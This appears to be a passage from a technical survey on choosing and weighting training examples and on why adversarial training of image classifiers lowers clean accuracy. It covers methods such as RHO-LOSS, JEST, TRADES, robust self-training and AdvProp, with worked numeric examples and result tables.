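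Boosting, an older technique used in some early face detectors, has the same weakness, and its effect is easy to calculate. Boosting combines many simple classifiers into one. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, each round trains a simple classifier on weighted examples and then increases the weight of the examples it got wrong. If the weighted error rate in a round is e, the weight of a misclassified example grows by a factor of (1 − e)/e relative to a correctly classified one. If e is 0.3 in every round, the factor is 2.33, and an example misclassified ten rounds in a row ends up with about 4,800 times the weight of one classified correctly each time. A mislabelled example is likely to be counted as wrong in many rounds, because the predictions of a classifier that has learned the true pattern will keep differing from the false label, and later rounds then largely fit mistakes in the data.

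### Weights that wear off

The simple classifiers in boosting cannot fit every example, so the example weights determine which errors they make. Large neural networks can usually fit their entire training set, which may leave no errors for the weights to influence. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer had any clear relation to them.

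This happens because, once every training example is correct, training can still reduce the loss by scaling up all the scores. For a confident correct answer, the loss is roughly e^(−s), where s is the score in favour of the right answer. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 1.5, and the second has a weight of 256. At first the second contributes more than 150 times as much to the total loss as the first. When further training has multiplied both scores by 20, the losses are e^(−20) and 256 · e^(−30), and the first contributes 86 times as much as the second. The exponential difference eventually exceeds any fixed weight, so the examples nearest the boundary end up determining where it lies, whatever their weights. Theorists had proved this for linear networks, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later extended the analysis to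 deep ones.

Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network weights restored part of the effect, as expected if growing scores are the cause. Removing examples from one class, instead of reducing their weight, also had a lasting effect.

Their experiments weighted whole classes, so they bear on hard examples only by analogy. When they adapted a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to fade, while people normally train that model for three or four. Training on very large datasets often uses each example at most once, so the choice of examples should matter throughout.

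Researchers have occasionally used weighting to improve robustness as well. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites a 2022 method that learns the weights through an adversarial procedure and reportedly makes networks harder to attack.

### Scoring what is still learnable

Large collections from the web are full of wrong labels, which is where picking by loss goes worst. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, measured how badly. At each step their program drew a large random batch and trained on a tenth of it, chosen by some rule. In some trials they first gave 10% of the examples a random label. The table shows the final accuracy with random choice, with choice by highest loss, and with their own method, RHO-LOSS:

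| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with wrong labels | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 with wrong labels | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and Clothing-1M contains a million photographs of clothes from the web with their original labels. Choosing training examples by loss helped only on clean CIFAR-10. With a tenth of the labels wrong, it performed very badly because the great majority of the selected examples were mislabelled.

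RHO-LOSS starts from the question of which example, if added to training, would most reduce the loss on held-out data. For an ideal learner, Bayes' rule shows that the reduction equals the difference between two losses on the example itself. One is the loss of a model trained on the data so far, and the other is the loss of a model that has trained on the held-out data as well. Computing this exactly is impractical, so Mindermann and colleagues train a small reference model once, on the held-out data only, and use

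score = (learner's loss on the example) − (reference model's loss on the example)

Here is how it ranks three photographs, with made-up probabilities:

| Photograph | Learner's probability for the label | Learner's loss | Reference model's probability | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "dog" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.69 |
| Dog in an odd pose | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.08 |
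| Typical dog | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.10 |

Ranking by the learner's loss alone would put the mislabelled cat first, but the score subtracts the reference model's loss and puts the odd dog first. The reference model predicts the dog's label well, and the learner does not yet. Both models have a high loss on the cat, because nothing in the held-out data helps to predict a wrong label, so the difference is small.

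On Clothing-1M, networks of several designs needed on average 18 times fewer updates to match training on randomly chosen examples. The reference model can be poor, and here it was only 62% accurate. The saving in computation was smaller, about 2.7 times, because the program has to compute the loss of ten examples for every one it trains on. The size of the saving also depends on which computation is counted. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a comparison of ways to speed up the training of language models, separates training the reference model, running it over the whole dataset, and scoring each batch with the learner. The first two can be spread over many training runs, but every run has to do the third itself unless spare machines do the scoring.

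Wrong labels are a separate problem from adversarial robustness, which Mindermann and colleagues did not test. Their method may even reduce robustness, because it gives low scores to outliers, and an adversary looks for such inputs. The low scores are sensible for reducing average loss, since unusual inputs rarely appear at test time and so contribute little to it.

The same score works for much larger collections. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to over a billion images with captions from the web. The networks learn to match each image with its own caption and with none of the others in the batch, so how hard an example is depends on the other examples in the batch. A caption about a beagle is a harder negative for a photograph of a spaniel than for one of a bridge. The method, JEST,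 therefore scores whole batches. It selects 32,768 of 327,680 candidates over 16 rounds, and in each round it scores the remaining candidates together with those already chosen. The reference model was trained on a smaller collection, strictly filtered for image and text quality.

JEST needed up to 13 times fewer updates to match the best previous model of its kind, which had trained on 40 billion examples. A version that scores images at low resolution needed about 10 times less computation. Selecting batches by the learner's loss alone gave smaller gains, and these shrank faster as the selection became stricter. When the web data was not filtered as usual, ordinary training lost about 4 points of accuracy on ImageNet, while JEST lost almost nothing (76.9% against 76.7%), so its score was evidently removing much of the same bad data. All these results are for ordinary classification and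 retrieval, and Evans and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks.

The reference model thus strongly affects what the final network is good at. The best reference model itself did worse than an ordinarily trained network on six of eight benchmarks, but the network trained with its help did better than the ordinary one on six. Developers of reasoning models make a related choice when they select problems by pass rate.

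### How much data there is

Another approach, data pruning, selects examples once, before training starts. The usual advice was to keep the hard examples, since the easy ones are redundant. In some earlier work, training on only the hardest half of CIFAR-10 did not reduce accuracy. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that keeping the hard examples is best only when the initial dataset is large, and that keeping the easy ones is better when it is small.

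Sorscher and colleagues derived this for a linear classifier that learns from labels given by another linear classifier, the "teacher". An example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's boundary. Easy examples are enough to locate the boundary roughly, but hard ones are needed to place it exactly. When the training set is small, a learner that gets only hard examples never finds the rough position and overfits. A learner with a large training set already has the rough position, so more easy examples add almost nothing. The researchers then pruned CIFAR-10 to various sizes, trained a standard network on what was left, and again found that the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the amount of data grew.

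The theory also predicts that the linear classifier's error can fall exponentially with the number of training examples if they are the hardest ones, rather than in inverse proportion to their number, as it does with randomly chosen examples. This requires keeping a smaller share of the examples as the collection grows. At any fixed share, the exponential decline soon gives way to the slower one. In experiments on three image datasets, including ImageNet, error fell faster than it usually does.

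*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes that pruning data by a score for each example can beat the usual scaling rate. It argues that the largest gains would have to come from heavy pruning, but that these methods are generally unsuitable when 30% of the data or less is kept. Finding a good score is also hard. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten measures of difficulty on ImageNet and found that most worked poorly, while the best needed heavy computation and a label for every image.

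Their theory also assumes a teacher that is never wrong, so every hard example has a valid label. On web data, the hardest examples are often mislabelled, and Evans and colleagues describe selecting high-loss examples as a method for small, clean datasets that tends to do more harm than good on large, uncurated ones. Having a large dataset is therefore a reason to prefer hard examples only if a reference model or some other filter first removes the unlearnable ones. The finding that easy examples are better when data are scarce may help explain why Lee and colleagues improved adversarial training by leaving out hard images.

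## Image classifiers trained on perturbed images: the loss of accuracy and its causes

Training on images with small pixel changes has usually made image classifiers less accurate, whereas object detectors became more accurate when trained against an adversary that hid parts of objects. The standard example of this loss in classifiers is the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained only on PGD examples with ε = 8.

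The same network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a loss of 7.9 points. In return, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under the strongest PGD attack. Its accuracy was 86.0% against a weaker attacker that could compute perturbations only on an ordinarily trained copy of the network. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and robust accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack, although ε was 0.3 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

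### Clean errors and boundary errors

Errors on unaltered images, or clean errors, also count as errors under attack, because the adversary can leave those images unchanged. The remaining errors under attack are boundary errors, in which the network classifies the unaltered image correctly but the image lies close enough to the decision boundary for the adversary to push it across.

TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, treats the two kinds of error separately. For each image it minimises

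L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The loss L on the clean image discourages clean errors. The D term discourages any change of prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. Raising β puts more emphasis on stability and less on clean accuracy.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, list clean and robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for three ways of training. Subtracting them gives the boundary errors:

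| Training | Clean errors | Boundary errors | All errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |

Each row of the table has many fewer boundary errors than the row above it, but some more clean errors. An explanation of the loss of accuracy has to account for these added clean errors, but several proposed explanations mainly address the boundary errors that remain.

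### The cost across 186 networks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison mentioned earlier, covers all 186 networks on the leaderboard. Where he found no published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of the same design, he used the figure for the closest design that had one.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to ordinary network | Same, exact matches only |
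|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

In the second row, the budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images rather than the change in each pixel. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

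A few networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the straight-line budget and at most 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gains all come from networks that only approximately match their counterparts, and the best network with an exact match there was 0.84 points less accurate than its counterpart. The ImageNet matches are exact, but some of Bunzel's scores for ordinary ImageNet networks come from an older training recipe, so better training in general may explain the gain.

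The most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over the years. Robust ImageNet classifiers published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard.

VanillaBench is a preprint, and about half of its matches are approximate. Some of its captions are inconsistent with its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%, so the tables are the safer source. The comparison may also understate the loss of accuracy, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8 used extra training data that their ordinary counterparts generally lacked.

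Training on perturbed images reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets have 50,000 training images and the limit on perturbation size was the same. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and therefore a tenth as many images of each, which suggests that a shortage of data is part of the cause.

### Robustness takes more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness can require far more training examples than accuracy on unperturbed inputs, even in a very simple problem.

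Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and an input has 10,000 features, each equal to y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. A single feature predicts the label poorly, but all of them together determine it almost perfectly. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier, whose ideal weights are all 1.

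With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, so the weights are mostly noise. On ordinary inputs, the classifier's score in favour of the correct label still averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is about 99.99%.

An adversary then changes each feature by up to ε = 0.5. As in the attack worked by hand earlier, this lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

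| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Fall in score under attack | Average score left | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 20,300 | −10,300 | about 0% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 10,800 | −800 | about 30% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 7,500 | 2,500 | over 99% |

On ordinary inputs, the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel out. But the adversary chooses the direction of change for each feature separately, so every error helps the attack. With the ideal weights, the attack would lower the score by only 5,000, and the classifier would almost never fail. A robust classifier therefore exists for this problem, but one example is not enough data for the learner to find it.

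Schmidt and colleagues studied problems in which the noise grows as the fourth root of the number of features, d. One example is always enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for 99% robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d, where ε is the size of the perturbation. For the same ε, a learner with a hundred times as many features needs about ten times as many examples. They also proved that no learning method can do much better.

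In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on test images was only 47%. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it generalised poorly mainly under attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did.

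Schmidt and colleagues also suggest why MNIST is so much easier. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can undo most perturbations by rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer. In a second theoretical problem, where each feature takes one of two values, linear classifiers still needed many examples for robustness, but a classifier that rounded its inputs first needed no more examples than it did for clean accuracy. Adding a rounding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness.

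A need for more data explains why robust accuracy is low, but it does not by itself explain why clean accuracy falls. In the Gaussian problem, clean accuracy is excellent whether or not the classifier is robust.

### Correctly labelled examples that do harm

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding training examples can increase the error on ordinary inputs, even when every label is correct and the model can represent the true rule exactly.

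In the example, a learner predicts a number from three input features. The correct answer is the first feature plus w₃ times the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, w₃). Among the weights that fit all its training examples, the learner picks those with the smallest sum of squares.

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1). It reveals w₃ and says nothing about the other two weights, so the learner sets them both to 0. The first weight is wrong by 1, and the second is correct.
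2. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. It reveals that the first two weights add up to 1, but not how to divide that total between them. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, so both weights are now wrong by 0.5.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the features vary in ordinary inputs. Let the average squared values of the first two features be λ₁ and λ₂, and suppose the features vary independently around zero. The average squared error was λ₁ before the extra example and is 0.25·(λ₁ + λ₂) after it. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, because the extra example reduced the mistake in the first feature but introduced one in the second, which varies much more.

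A theorem about linear regression shows that the loss of accuracy arises when training favours small weights and there are too few examples to determine every weight. The loss disappears once there are enough examples. Large networks also have far more weights than training examples, and training tends to settle on simple solutions, but the theorem does not cover them, so the evidence for networks is experimental. As Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled CIFAR-10 images, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank.

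If too little data is the cause, unlabelled images might help, since they show how ordinary inputs vary. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Let it label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both collections, with the ordinary loss on the clean images and the adversarial loss on perturbed ones.

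The labels from the ordinary network are sometimes wrong, but they keep the new network's predictions close to those of an accurate one. For linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method never has a higher error on ordinary inputs than ordinary training. They then tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and ε = 8:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
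|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Same, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Same, with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both accuracies rose by several points, so the original networks had not reached a fixed limit. But the extra images also helped ordinary training, so the gap in clean accuracy between it and Mądry and colleagues' method only narrowed, from 7.9 points to 4.6. Robust self-training closed the gap completely only at small ε.

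The ordinary loss on the extra images was essential. An earlier method that only required stable predictions on them had a clean accuracy of 83.2%, lower than TRADES achieved without any extra images.

Training on perturbed images does not always lower clean accuracy. When the adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, training on the worst of ten random choices raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. The 0.4-point gain in clean accuracy could be chance, but there was clearly no large loss. With robust self-training, clean accuracy rose to 95.8%. Tilted and off-centre objects are common in ordinary photographs, unlike patterns of pixel changes computed from a network's gradient.

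Xie and colleagues, whose perturbed images raised accuracy, blame this kind of mismatch between clean and perturbed images for the usual loss.

### Features that predict well but break easily

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial problem in which a classifier needs many weak features for high accuracy, and an adversary can reverse all of them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real photographs. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function g that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is at least some positive amount. A useful feature is robust if the average of y·g(x + δ) stays above zero by some margin even when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image. Otherwise it is non-robust, or fragile.

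Their best-known experiment trains a network on fragile features alone:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a target class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result in the ordinary way.

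To a person, most labels in the new training set look wrong. But a network trained on it classified ordinary test images well, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a later paper that disputes Ilyas and colleagues' interpretation of the result. When the target classes are random, the visible objects do not predict the labels, so the network can only have learned from the small perturbations. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes, such as cats.

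In another version, the target class depended on the original class, so the visible objects did predict the new labels. A network that relied on those objects would fail on ordinary test images, where a dog is labelled "dog". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks still learned the fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a robust network.

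Fragile features also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, because both have learned the same patterns from the data. But they do not account for every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights and do not add or remove any useful feature. A network should be able to correct such a bug without losing information about the label.

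These experiments establish that fragile features carry enough information to classify photographs. They do not measure how much clean accuracy a network loses by ignoring those features, because robust features may carry the same information. If they do, a network with enough data could ignore the fragile features without losing accuracy. If some classes can be told apart only by fragile features, ignoring those features will reduce accuracy however much data there is.

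Ordinary progress in image recognition may also improve robustness. Researchers reported at ICLR 2025 that better ImageNet models tolerate larger perturbations but rely less on the features that matter to people. Tolerance of perturbations is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the features people use.

### Altered images that no longer match their labels

A perturbed image keeps the original image's label, which is correct only if ε is small enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ε of 8 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

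They began by asking how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, which came from programs that generate pictures resembling CIFAR-10. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of images D:

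loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Fitting sets the constants A, B, α, β and E. As N and D grow, the terms containing them shrink towards zero, and the loss approaches E. A version of the formula also accounts for the quality of the artificial images. Even for unlimited images of perfect quality, E was about 0.5, which Bartoldson and colleagues translate into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The study's best network trained on 500 million images, with one real image for every seven artificial ones. Its clean accuracy was 93.7% and its robust accuracy was 73.7%, about 3 points above the previous record. By the study's estimate, robust accuracy close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around a billion times as many as this network needed.

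To examine the remaining errors, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that this network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to name the object in each altered image, and the people then did the same for the originals. The people named about 64% of the altered images correctly, an accuracy about 25% lower than on the originals. The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An altered image of a horse, for example, might look like a different animal.

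If people correctly classified every altered image that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit in the scaling law. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Some of this evidence is weak. There were only three human participants, all on the research team, and some of the images were hard to name even before the attack. The agreement between the two 90% figures may also be a coincidence, since one is extrapolated far beyond any training run. The drop in accuracy from the original to the altered images is more convincing, because every participant showed it. It is also consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between real photographs of different classes, since an altered horse can look like a deer without being close to any real photograph of a deer.

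Invalid test images, which an attack has changed so much that their labels no longer fit, lower measured robust accuracy but don't affect clean accuracy. Clean accuracy could suffer only if attacks also produce invalid images during training, because the network would then learn false labels. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training attacks do produce such images, but don't estimate how much this lowers accuracy. The problem may grow as networks become more robust, because an attack can fool a weak network with changes that mean nothing to a person, but has to change what the picture shows to fool a robust one.

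### Hard images become harder

Perturbation also changes which examples dominate training. Lee and colleagues proved for a linear classifier that an attack increases the influence of hard examples much more than that of easy ones. The influence of an example on training depends largely on 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose that p is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s, and that the attack lowers every score by 1:

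| Example | Score | 1 − p | Score under attack | 1 − p under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0.007 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.622 |

The easy example is far from the boundary and gains about 0.01, while the hard one gains about 0.24. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. As ε rose from 0 to 8, errors on the 10,000 hardest training images grew considerably, while errors on the 10,000 easiest barely changed.

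They argue that a network under attack can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. When they trained adversarially on all the images, the network eventually classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest correctly under attack. When they left these images out of training, its robust accuracy on them was close to zero. On the 5,000 easiest images, accuracy stayed well above zero even when the network had not trained on them.

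Training on small subsets gave the clearest difference:

| Training set | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest images | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest images | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary training but nearly useless for adversarial training. Models trained adversarially on them had robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing.

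Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, even though it left the network with a fifth less data. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Lee and colleagues also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy hardly changed. The network had therefore learned little from the correct labels of these images that helped it classify other images under attack.

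Memorisation does not explain the loss of accuracy, however. Removing the 10,000 hardest images lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%, so training on them improved accuracy on ordinary inputs even though it reduced robustness. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network learns fragile features from these images.

A milder treatment avoided most of the loss. Networks are normally trained to assign a probability of 1 to the correct class. Lee and colleagues lowered this target for harder images to discourage memorisation. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.0%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 87.1%. Lowering the target equally for all images, with the same average reduction, gave a robust accuracy of 52.0%, so the benefit came from treating the hard images differently.

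### More or less weight near the boundary

An adversary can most easily push an image across the decision boundary when it is already near it, so it seems natural to concentrate training on such images. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, is based on this reasoning. It penalises changes in the network's prediction under attack more heavily when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the unperturbed image.

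Lee and colleagues' results support the opposite policy. In their theory, the hard images are those near the boundary, and giving these images less influence improved robustness. When they combined their softer labels with MART, robust accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 52.2% to 53.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. MART was therefore more robust when the hardest images had less influence, but a one-point gain does not refute its approach.

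MART's apparent benefit also depends on the attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests, MART had higher robust accuracy than TRADES against PGD (59.1% vs. 58.5%) but lower accuracy against a stronger attack (52.2% vs. 54.1%). Some of the extra robustness that seems to come from weighting difficult images may therefore be specific to PGD. Tests of a weighting scheme need at least one attack that differs from the one used in training.

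Researchers disagree about which images networks overfit. Lee and colleagues observed that robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network began to fit the hardest training images. In 2022, Yu and colleagues proposed a method to stop networks overfitting images with a low loss under attack. The first diagnosis calls for giving hard images less weight in training, and the second calls for giving them more.

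The best weight for a training image probably depends on why the image is near the decision boundary. As in ordinary hard example mining, a high loss can come from an uncommon pose or a false label, and the attack may have made the label false. A rule based on loss or distance to the boundary treats these cases alike. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes fragile features from adversarial bugs, which raises a similar difficulty because giving up a feature loses useful information and correcting a bug does not.

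The effect of removing hard images also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Removing the hardest tenth of the images lowered robust accuracy from 83.0% to 82.7% at ε = 2, but raised it from 51.8% to 52.6% at ε = 8. Hard images thus reduce robust accuracy only when the adversary is strong enough. In these experiments, the softer labels were the safer choice because they helped at every budget.

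### What more data and a smaller budget would change

Newer networks lose much less accuracy on CIFAR-10 than early ones did. Mądry and colleagues' network was 7.9 percentage points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached a clean accuracy of 93.7% at the same ε, only about 2 to 3 points below ordinarily trained networks of similar design. Better training methods contributed, but the main changes were larger networks and hundreds of millions of additional images. This is what we would expect if the loss comes mostly from too little data, as in the examples of Raghunathan and colleagues.

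Memorisation should also decline with more data, at least for images that are hard because they are rare, since an unusual pose is no longer rare when the training set contains thousands like it. Adding more images does not make a mislabelled one useful.

Invalid labels result from the choice of ε, the perturbation budget. More data cannot remove them, because an adversary with the same budget can make the new images' labels invalid too. The choice of ε also affects which features are fragile, since a feature is fragile only if the permitted changes can reverse it. More data helps with fragile features only if the robust features are enough to identify every object.

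Lee and colleagues' networks show how strongly the cost depends on the budget. With the same design and training method, and attacks of the same size in training and testing, the results were:

| ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 83.0% |

The comparison cannot show which cause matters most, because a smaller ε weakens all of them at once. For instance, halving ε in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues cuts the number of examples needed for robustness to about a quarter.

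A smaller budget also protects against fewer attacks. A single ε for all images is a crude limit, because the same change of 8 leaves most CIFAR-10 pictures recognisable but turns some into pictures of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore propose removing these invalid images from the test set and designing attacks that can't produce them.

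## AdvProp and FreeLB: perturbed inputs that raised accuracy

Training on adversarially perturbed images usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images. In 2019, Xie and colleagues reported the first exception for supervised training on the full ImageNet dataset. Their method, AdvProp, perturbs images with PGD and keeps the original labels, as Mądry and colleagues did, but also trains on an equal number of clean images. Xie and colleagues aimed only to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs.

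The AdvProp experiments first reproduced the usual loss of accuracy from training on perturbed images. They used EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. B3 classified 81.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly after ordinary training, and 78.2% after training only on perturbed images with ε = 4.

Next they trained on perturbed images for the first 175 passes through the data and on clean images after that. B3 recovered to 81.5%, just below its accuracy with ordinary training, and B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above. The larger network had apparently learned something useful from the perturbed images. Xie and colleagues therefore attributed the usual loss of accuracy to clean and perturbed images following different distributions, so that a network trained on one does not transfer well to the other. They suspected that training on clean images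 last overwrote part of what the network had learned, so they looked for a way to train on both kinds at once.

### A second set of normalisation layers

Simply mixing the two kinds of image had usually lowered accuracy on large datasets. Xie and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers that keeps the network's intermediate values, or features, at a steady scale. For a feature with value x, it outputs

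γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the current batch, and γ and β are weights that training adjusts. At test time the network uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 4 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean μ is 3 and the standard deviation σ is about 1.41. Before γ and β are applied, normalisation turns the clean average into −0.71 and the perturbed average into +0.71. If the network normalised the two groups separately, both averages would become 0. Xie and colleagues argued that mixed statistics like these don't describe either group properly.

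AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for perturbed ones. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network with PGD while it uses the auxiliary set, which gives a perturbed copy of the batch.
3. Compute the loss of the clean batch with the main set and the loss of the perturbed batch with the auxiliary set.
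4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

All other layers are shared. The auxiliary set adds only 0.5% to the number of weights in B7 during training. The finished network doesn't include it, so AdvProp slows training but not the deployed network.

### Larger networks gained more

Xie and colleagues tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three harder collections. ImageNet-A contains the naturally difficult photographs described earlier. Stylized-ImageNet removes the texture from photographs and keeps the overall shapes. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, and its score is an error measure, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result of ordinary training first and of AdvProp second:

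| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 81.7 → 81.9 | 17.9 → 18.0 | 17.8 → 21.4 | 62.9 → 57.8 |
| B5 | 83.7 → 84.3 | 29.4 → 34.4 | 20.8 → 24.4 | 62.3 → 56.2 |
| B7 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 37.7 → 44.7 | 21.8 → 26.6 | 59.4 → 52.9 |

The accuracy of an even larger network, B8, rose from 84.8% to 85.5%. This was the best ImageNet result without extra data at the time, and it beat a network that had 9.4 times as many weights and had also trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

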